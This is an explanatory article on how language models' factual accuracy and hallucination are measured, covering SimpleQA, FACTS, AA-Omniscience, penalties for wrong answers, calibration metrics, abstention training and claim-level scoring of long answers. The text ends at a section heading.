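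Haas and colleagues looked for wrong labels by comparing the answer key with the source pages and with answers from models that could search. They corrected the labels they could and removed questions that were ambiguous or whose sources conflicted. They also relaxed the grading of numbers, which SimpleQA had required to match the key to its last significant figure. When asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model answered 2,111,532, and the original grader marked it wrong because the key was 2,111,578. The new key accepts anything from about 2.0 to 2.2 million, which is generous for a question that asked for the exact number but better than the old rule.

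Haas and colleagues also revised the grader's instructions. After having it mark the same replies ten times, they read the ones it marked least consistently. It was often inconsistent on long replies and on replies that offered several candidate answers. The new grader ignores additional information that does not contradict the answer key, and it marks a list of guesses as not attempted unless the model settles on one. Scores on the two versions are therefore not quite comparable, even for questions that appear in both.

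### The scores, and what the instructions do to them

Two models with the same F can behave very differently. In the results that Haas and colleagues published in September 2025, Claude Opus 4 had an F of 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.2 (out of 100):

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.7% |

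F does not show which model suits a given user. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4, so someone who would look up whatever the model declined to answer should prefer Claude Opus 4. Gemini is the better choice for a quiz contestant who isn't penalized for wrong answers.

How often a model declines also depends on the tester's instructions. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the test itself and reports plain accuracy. Its *SimpleQA Verified* reports that, when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Among the models it tested again, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a clearer measure of how much each model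 can recall, but they no longer show whether it would have declined a question it couldn't answer. Epoch AI has withdrawn its older scores, and a difference between one of them and a newer score could come from the change in instructions as well as from the model.

Recall has improved quickly. The best model in the original 2024 study, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of SimpleQA correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists 94% as the best score for any model, 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. The latter two models were both released that February.

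A score of 94% leaves little room to separate the best models. The questions and answers are also public and could have entered a model's training data, so it is hard to know how much of the score reflects general knowledge. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

### The FACTS suite

Google's answer to worn-out tests was a larger one, half of it secret. In December 2025 it launched the FACTS suite with Kaggle, a data-science platform that runs the tests and holds the private questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

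- *Parametric* has 2,104 questions for the model to answer from memory (its parameters).
- *Search* has 1,884 questions, and gives every model the same search engine.
- *Multimodal* has about 1,500 questions about images.
- *Grounding* tests whether a long reply keeps to a document supplied with the question.

For Parametric, the researchers wanted facts that people ask about but models tend not to know. They started with questions that reflected many users' interests and kept those on the least common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, drafted an answer to each, and the researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer. They then tested five publicly downloadable models on the questions, without search, and discarded every question that any of the five got right. Three people checked each remaining question. One question that remained was who played harmonica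 on the theme of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

Cheng and colleagues average the accuracies on the four parts to get the FACTS score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest at launch, 68.8%. Further down the table, three models came out within two points of each other:

| Model | FACTS score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
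| o3 | 52.0% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 40.1% | 51.5% | 64.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 have almost the same average score. But Claude scores 62.1% on Grounding against o3's 36.2%, a large advantage for summarising a contract, while o3 scores nearly twice as high on trivia without a search tool. The average weights the four tasks equally, and few people divide their time that way.

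Different models also led different parts in later results. In March 2026, Doroshenko reported in the newsletter The Aggregate Digest that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Kaggle's leaderboard on Search with 85.6% and Parametric with 78.9%, while GPT-5.2 led on Grounding with 76.2%. Doroshenko listed the older Gemini 2.5 Pro first on Multimodal. The top scores on Search and Parametric had each risen by about two points since December, not much more than the margin of error.

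### What search adds

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on Parametric, answering from memory, and 73.2% on Search, using a search engine. Parametric and Search are different sets of hard questions, so the 43-point difference can't be credited to the search tool alone. Many Search questions require several steps, such as adding up the birth years of three Olympic boxers, and the researchers removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The scores don't show how Claude Opus 4.5 would have done on Parametric with search or on Search without it.

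Measuring the effect of search requires asking the same questions with and without it. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools did almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, where the best F score without tools was 55.6. Search made far less difference on an early version of the two-step questions in FACTS, which replace a name with a description ("Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon). Cheng and colleagues report that the Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. A model with a search engine can easily look up a single fact, but a two-step question also requires it to work out what to look up. Those models are old, and the scores of over 80% on Search suggest that newer ones are much better at this.

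Search may also change how a model fails. On Parametric, Claude Opus 4.5 declined 14% of the questions and answered about 55% wrongly. On Search, it scored 73.2%, declined 17% and answered about 10% wrongly, so most of its failures there were declined questions rather than false answers. The questions also differ between the two tests, so search may not explain all of the change.

### Hard questions and everyday ones

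Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* interprets the 68.8% to mean that the best AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time across these tasks. One problem with this reading is that a reply can fail without containing a false statement. On Multimodal, Gemini 3 Pro failed 53.9% of the questions, but about 11 percentage points of that came from replies that contradicted nothing and left out something essential.

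A bigger problem with applying the figure to everyday use is that the testers picked questions for being hard. In the last step of making SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues took the 1,073 questions that remained after the repairs and discarded 73 that the leading models all answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F from 58.4 to 55.6, though the model itself had not changed.

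Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 questions, of which 900 are easy and 100 are as hard as those in a test. If it answers them all, and gets 98% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, it makes 18 + 60 = 78 errors, a rate of 7.8%. A test of only the hard questions would give an error rate of 60%. Both figures are correct, but the user needs the first, and calculating it requires knowing the mix of questions people ask. A later section describes how researchers estimate that mix.

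Selection can also distort comparisons between models, since a test built from GPT-4's mistakes is likely to be harder for GPT-4 and related models. Wei and colleagues checked this by testing Anthropic's models, which also did badly, with a best accuracy of 28.9%. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem on Parametric by filtering the questions with models they did not rank.

Everyday error rates may be as high as the test scores suggest, or higher, because real questions are often vague or out of date and often ask for more than one fact. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared 16 models on 600 queries, asking for the same facts on their own and as part of a longer request. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but fail to give the same date in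 an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the reply a fact appeared, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs.

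## Scoring confidence and "I don't know"

Under plain accuracy, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, and even the F-score can reward a guess with only a one-in-three chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is a large part of why language models still state falsehoods. In their account, pretraining leaves a model with some facts it cannot get right. Later training could teach the model to decline questions about those facts, but the tests developers compete on reward guessing more than declining.

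### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and colleagues compare generating a statement with classifying a statement as valid or invalid, and prove that a model that would do badly at classifying must also make errors when generating. In their classification test, half of the examples are valid statements and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are *E* possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Then

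error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that passes the 1/*E* threshold and the share of the training text that does.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, which is below the threshold, and the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one. Valid statements make up half of the test, so the classifier's misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ = 0, the formula gives a generation error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate would be 364/365, also about 99.7%.

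A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because people seldom write "I don't know" in the training text. Its δ would be close to 1, so the formula would not require it to make any errors. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it makes adjustments that fit the training text better. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve the fit.

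To estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method, which relies on the share of observations that occur exactly once. Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays, eight of Einstein's and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten are *singletons*, so about one in five further statements would probably concern somebody new. A calibrated model will answer questions about these new people and nearly always be wrong. If 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have learned the singletons themselves, since their share is only used to estimate how much it missed.

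"About" covers some sizeable corrections. With *s* for the singleton rate and *N* for the number of training examples, the bound (which holds with 99% probability) is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with *s* = 20% and δ = 0, this is 18% when *N* is 100 million but less than 8% when *N* is one million. The theorem also assumes that facts are independent and that each can be written in only one way.

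Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. Spelling has a pattern, but the model fits it poorly because it handles chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text.

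All of this applies to a model straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a developer could easily build a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest. They therefore need another explanation for why models still produce falsehoods after later training.

### Marks for guessing

If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score however small *p* is, so a model that answered "I don't know" exactly when it should would rank below an otherwise identical model that always guessed.

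Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its criteria "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

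The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is harder to establish that it explains how models behave. That claim depends on developers training their models to do well on these tests, and Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different marking schemes. They do reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, a 2023 model. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs, and less closely afterwards. That fits the argument, though reinforcement learning also changes many other things about a model.

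### A penalty to match a confidence target

The remedy is to deduct marks for wrong answers, as some versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have done. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

p − k(1 − p)

which is above 0 only if p > k/(1 + k). A tester who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a target *t* should therefore set t = k/(1 + k), which rearranges to

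k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (0.75/0.25), and 9 points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% target in the September 2025 version of their paper, which must be a slip, because 2 is the penalty for a target of two thirds. A model that is 70% sure gains 0.1 points on average by answering if the penalty is 2, but loses 0.2 if it is 3.

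Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the confidence target and the penalty in the test's instructions, so that one model can be best at every target by adjusting how often it declines. If the penalty is secret, the ranking depends on which penalty the tester chose, because a model that often declines will win under some penalties and one that often guesses will win under others. They also want these rules added to the tests that developers already compete on, since another specialised hallucination test would do little while the popular ones still reward guessing.

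The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the user and the task. Kalai and colleagues concede this and settle for penalties that are somewhat arbitrary but known in advance. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" do not cover every sensible reply. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

### Two models and the price of an error

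In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test that deducts marks for wrong answers. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded any that were ambiguous or easy. Models answer without a search tool, and are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

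One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A grader model would mark "28.0" as incorrect and "25" as partially correct, a grade that SimpleQA lacks. With *c* correct, *m* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + m + i + n)
- hallucination rate = i / (m + i + n)
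- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + m + i + n)

The denominator of this hallucination rate is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when right and wrong answers are equally common.

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, while model B gets 45 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 45. (Neither gives a partially correct answer.) A's accuracy is 60% and B's is 45%. A's hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75%, and B's is 10/55, or about 18%. Only 30 of the 90 answers A gave were wrong, although a hallucination rate of 75% may suggest that most were.

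| Points lost per wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | A |
| 0.5 | 45 | 40 | A |
| 1 (the net score) | 30 | 35 | B |
| 3 | −30 | 15 | B |

A gives 15 more right answers than B and 20 more wrong ones. The two models tie if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 0.75 points (15/20). Someone filling in a tax return should choose B, because an error there does much more harm than that penalty reflects. The result might be different if the models were told in advance that a wrong answer loses 3 points, because A might then decline more questions.

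AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer. This corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, above which a model gains on average by answering, but the instructions contain no number. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer, yet it might reasonably read "only if you are confident" as a reason to decline. Low scores can result from how a model interprets the instructions as well as from a poor sense of what it can recall. Kalai and colleagues wanted targets to be stated in order to remove this difficulty.

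### Scores from November 2025 to autumn 2026

At launch, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (in its "high" setting) were more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. No model led in every subject. In its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

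Scores have since risen a long way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives these results for autumn 2026:

| Measure | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rise from 4.8 to 54 is an imperfect measure of progress because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis warns that this change alone lowers most models' scores. Scores on the original questions are more comparable. On those, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33 in March 2026. Its monthly *AA-Omniscience* pages then had Claude Fable 5 with 43 in August and GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 44 by early September. A small part of the gain may come from changes in marking, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised several of its tests in August,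 including this one, and reported slightly higher scores as a result.

On the original questions, the best net score rose by about 39 points in ten months. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the rise. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private, and when it launched version 1.1, it found that 86 models scored almost the same on both sets.

The leading models improved in different ways. Claude 4.1 Opus, in November 2025, got 36 of every 100 questions right and about 31 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026, got 67 right and had a net score of 43, so it got about 24 wrong. It gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it could recall more. It still gave wrong answers to about 24 of the 33 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 73%, compared with 48% for the older model.

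Gemini 4 Carbon owes its lead much more to declining to answer. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% on version 1.1 imply that it gets about 59 of every 100 questions right and only 5 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and about 22 wrong on the same set. The choice between them resembles the one between models A and B, and these two tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is roughly half the credit for a right one.

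### Why a tiny model can have one of the lowest hallucination rates

In August and September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1%. It has one billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Its rate was low because it declines the vast majority of the questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its net score was −1, which together with the hallucination rate implies that it got hardly any right. Other models of about its size guess freely and score between −70 and −89.

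A larger version, MiniCPM5-2B, shows how the denominator produces such results. It attempts 29% of the questions and answers 8% of all questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it a net score of −12, so about 20% of its replies are wrong. Its hallucination rate is 22%, which is those 20 wrong answers divided by the 92 questions in every 100 that it did not answer correctly. Yet about seven in ten of the answers it gives are wrong.

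| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8 | about 20 | 22% | about 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | about 24 | about 73% | at least 24% |

(The last figure for Claude Fable 5.1 depends on how many questions it declined. It is 24% if it declined none and 26% if it declined all the rest.)

MiniCPM5-2B looks more than three times as trustworthy if judged by hallucination rate alone. That rate measures only how often a model gives a wrong answer when it cannot give the right one. A developer may want to know this, since Jackson and colleagues suggest that models which recall little but decline readily could work well with a search tool, because they would pass on the questions they cannot answer. But a person reading the answers needs to know how many of them are wrong, which the published rate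 does not measure.

### Measuring stated confidence

Declining to answer is all-or-nothing, but a model can also attach a probability to each answer, and users can choose how high it must be for their task. These probabilities are useful only if they match how often the answers are right. A later section covers how readers respond to them.

The commonest measure is the *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

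ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence, of which 140 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. Accuracy is 70% in the first group, 20 percentage points below the stated confidence, and 55% in the second, 5 points below. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group: (200/300) × 0.20 + (100/300) × 0.05 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

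This much overconfidence is enough to make a user accept answers she should reject. If she requires at least 75% confidence, she would accept all 200 of the "90%" answers. With 1 point for each correct answer and a 3-point penalty for each wrong one, she would expect 180 correct answers and a score of 180 − 60 = 120. Only 140 are correct, so her actual score would be 140 − 180 = −40.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example it is

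(140 × 0.1² + 60 × 0.9² + 55 × 0.4² + 45 × 0.6²) / 300 = 0.25

A model that stated 50% confidence in every answer would also score 0.25, so these confidence figures are no more useful than a constant 50%. A model can't improve its Brier score on average by misstating its confidence. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states *s*, the expected score is q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s², which is lowest when s = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*.

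The two measures can conflict. The model in the example got 195 of 300 answers right, or 65%. If it had stated 65% confidence every time, its expected calibration error would have been 0, but a user could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. The expected calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the answers, because overconfident and underconfident answers in one wide group cancel out.

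A third measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), covers what calibration leaves out. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation of right from wrong answers would give 1. The model in the example scores 0.57.

### Training a model to decline

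If scoring shapes how models behave, rewarding a model during training for abstaining when appropriate should improve its behavior. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* by training a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

Wu and colleagues began with the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. Each training prompt named a random target *t* and explained the penalty, and the model received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This failed in preliminary runs, where the model declined about as often whatever the target. It declined questions even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues say the random targets made the reward too noisy to learn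 from. The size of the penalties may have contributed, since a single wrong answer at t = 0.99 loses 99 points. This result from one small model is not evidence against using confidence targets to score tests, but it does show that announcing a penalty is not enough to make a model act on it.

In their second method, Wu and colleagues dropped the targets from the prompt. The model stated a confidence *p* with each answer, and a simple rule outside the model withheld the answer if *p* was below the user's threshold. To calculate the reward, they rescaled the points so that no penalty could exceed 1 and averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This equals 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. Others, including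 Damani and colleagues in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had used similar rewards in 2025.

A third method needed no stated confidence. The training procedure already includes a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict the reward, and Wu and colleagues used its final prediction as the confidence. They tested all the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC |
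|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, rewarded only for right answers | 36.1% | 0.518 | 0.786 |
| Small model, rewarded for stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.161 | 0.902 |
| Small model, confidence from the critic | 38.7% | 0.141 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.208 | 0.706 |

The small model became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5 solved far more problems but was worse at telling which of its answers were right. If it had stated 68% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.218, hardly worse than the 0.208 it achieved. But the comparison favours the small model, because Wu and colleagues had trained it on mathematics to do this and had only prompted GPT-5.

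They also had the model attach a confidence to each step of a solution, although in training they could check only the final answer. Multiplying the steps' confidences gave a plausible total but didn't show which steps were doubtful, because ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. Using the lowest step confidence as the total worked better, since the model then had to mark at least one step as doubtful to give a low total.

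It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other subjects. Wu and colleagues tested the model, which was trained only on mathematics, on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Its AUC was 0.704, up from 0.561 before training. They describe its calibration error as comparable with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. On the smoothed measure they use, its error was 0.459, against 0.451 for Gemini, 0.307 for Grok and 0.098 for GPT-5, so the description is accurate for Gemini but generous for Grok.

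An error of 0.459 is also large in itself. The small model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so it could have come close to perfect calibration by stating 6% confidence for every answer. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it made the right choice (to answer correctly, or to withhold a wrong answer) on 54% of the questions, whereas declining every question would have been right on 94%. Training had taught the model to rank its answers on an unfamiliar subject, but not to state confidence levels that reflected how few questions it could answer.

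### Whether models use their own confidence

A model could decline a question because its internal computation indicates a low chance of being right, or just because the question resembles ones it learned to decline. Only the first kind of abstention is likely to remain reliable on new subjects.

Good evidence suggests that models contain information about whether their answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were accurate. Even before Wu and colleagues trained it to do so, the small Qwen3 model could separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.715 on BeyondAIME.

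A model can have this information without acting on it. In the failed experiment with stated targets, the same small model hardly adjusted its refusals to the target. In the successful one, the model only reported a number, and an outside rule decided which answers to withhold. The critic's predictions don't prove insight either. When Wu and colleagues tracked them through a solution, the predicted chance of success fell when the text reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that contained the mistake.

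Anthropic found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer unless the prompt contains a familiar name. This is the closest evidence of an internal signal that controls abstention, but the signal tracks familiarity rather than whether the answer is likely to be right.

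## Scoring long answers claim by claim and source by source

A short factual answer is right, wrong or missing, but much of what people ask chatbots to write is longer. A one-paragraph biography may contain 20 claims, 17 of them true, so neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes it. Testers therefore split long answers into claims, check each one and combine the results. If the answer has to rest on a document or cites its own sources, they also check whether those documents support it, which is a separate question from whether it is true.

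### A paragraph taken apart

Suppose someone asks a model for a short life of Marie Curie and gets this reply:

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, which she shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Her courage should inspire us all. She often played chess with Becquerel. She died in France in 1936."

A tester, or more often a program built around a language model, works through it in six steps:

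1. *Split the text into claims.* The last sentence makes two, one about the place of death and one about the year.
2. *Make each claim understandable alone.* "She died in 1936" becomes "Marie Curie died in 1936", because whoever checks the claim will not see the rest of the paragraph.
3. *Drop what nobody can verify.* The sentence about courage goes.
4. *Find evidence*, in an encyclopaedia or through a web search.
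5. *Label each claim* as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.
6. *Combine the labels* into a score.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Supported |
| She shared that prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Supported |
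| Marie Curie often played chess with Henri Becquerel | Not enough evidence |
| Marie Curie died in France | Supported |
| Marie Curie died in 1936 | Refuted (it was 1934) |

The evidence supports six of the eight claims, so the paragraph's *factual precision* is 75%. Its error rate could be one in eight or two in eight, depending on whether the chess claim counts as an error. Most scores count both "refuted" and "not enough evidence" as not supported.

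The score also depends on the size of the unit. If the paragraph is marked by sentence, the evidence fully supports only two of its four checkable sentences, so its precision drops to 50%. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded model-written biographies against Wikipedia both by claim and by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. The answers had about five claims per sentence. If errors fell at random, only about one in five such sentences would be error-free, so the errors must have clustered in the same sentences.

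Claims are also easier to mark consistently than sentences, because a sentence can be half right and graders differ over how to mark it. When Bouchard and colleagues had two grader models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, mark the same samples, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.84 for claims and between 0.63 and 0.70 for sentences.

### What FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore changed

Three scoring systems established this procedure, each by changing one or two of the steps.

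*FActScore*, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first to check long texts by splitting them into "atomic facts". It compares each fact with a trusted source, such as the Wikipedia page of a biography's subject, and reports the share that the source supports. The score measures precision, not how much the answer tells the reader, so a model that wrote only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 100%.

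*SAFE* (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024. It replaces the fixed source with web searches for each fact, so testers can use it on subjects that have no single reference page. It also adds a recall measure that credits supported facts up to a target number.

*VeriScore*, also from 2024, keeps the searches and the recall but extracts only verifiable claims. Without this step, a system might search for evidence of the sentence about courage in the Curie paragraph, mark it as unsupported, and so penalise the model for an opinion.

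The number of claims an answer appears to contain depends heavily on which system checks it. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran several systems on the same answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE checked about 94 claims per answer and VeriScore about 34. SAFE also made about 125 language model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore.

### Recall up to K claims

Precision can be perfect in an answer that is nearly empty, so SAFE and VeriScore combine it with recall. In principle, recall is the share of all the relevant facts that the answer includes. Nobody can list every relevant fact about Marie Curie, so the tester picks a number, *K*, and gives full recall to any answer with at least that many supported claims. With *n* claims in the answer and *S* of them supported:

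- factual precision = S / n
- recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K = 64 and answer A makes 40 claims, of which 34 are supported, its precision is 34/40 = 0.85, its recall is 34/64 = 0.53, and its F1 is 0.65. Answer B makes 8 claims, all supported. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 8/64 = 0.125, so its F1 is 0.22, about a third of A's, even though B contains no errors.

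Whether that is fair depends on the question. For a full biography, B leaves out most of what the reader wanted. For "How many planets are there?", eight supported claims are already more than enough, and A has buried the answer under 39 other claims, six of them unsupported. The ranking depends on K:

| K | F1 of answer A | F1 of answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.92 | 1.00 | B |
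| 16 | 0.92 | 0.67 | A |
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.22 | A |

B comes out ahead only if K is 9 or less.

The tester chooses K, usually without giving it to the model under test. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, define K as the number of correct claims to expect in the subject area. Wang and colleagues write that it is usually set to the average number of claims in the test's answers. This is convenient, but it makes the usual answer length the standard, so if chatbots generally write too much, the score will reward writing too much.

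A value of K chosen for one scoring system also can't be reused for another, because systems find different numbers of claims in the same answer. SAFE finds 94 claims in an average answer from Wang and colleagues' collection, so with K = 64 the answer would get full recall if all its claims were supported. VeriScore finds 34 claims in the same answer, so its recall could not exceed 0.53. For their own method, which checks whole sentences, Wang and colleagues set K to the average number of verifiable sentences.

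There is a further problem, which F1 at K shares with the F-score of SimpleQA. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1 at K = 2S / (n + K)

By the same arithmetic, while S is below K, an extra claim raises the score on average if its probability of being supported is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 33% for answer A and 11% for answer B. Once S reaches K, a new claim has to be more reliable than the average existing claim to raise the score.

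K therefore determines whether leaving out doubtful claims raises the score. Bouchard and colleagues had models write ten more answers to each prompt and scored every claim in the original by how consistently the other answers implied it. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. If an answer has 25 claims, 18 of them supported, this kind of filtering might leave 12 claims, 11 of them supported. F1 would then rise from 0.84 to 0.96 if K is 10 but fall from 0.72 to 0.59 if K is 25, even though the answer would contain one unsupported claim instead of seven.

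Leaving out doubtful claims scores far better than declining to answer, since an answer with no supported claims gets 0. Luo and colleagues trained models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave the unreliable material out of the final answer. Qwen3-14B's average F1 at K over five sets of questions rose from 67.5 to 73.1 (out of 100), while a version that abstained from whole questions fell to 44.2. VeriScore supplied the reliability labels for training and also scored the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect a good fit to VeriScore. But the comparison shows why methods that train a model to reply "I don't know" work poorly for long answers, where a model can usually answer part of the question.

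### Splitting that alters the meaning

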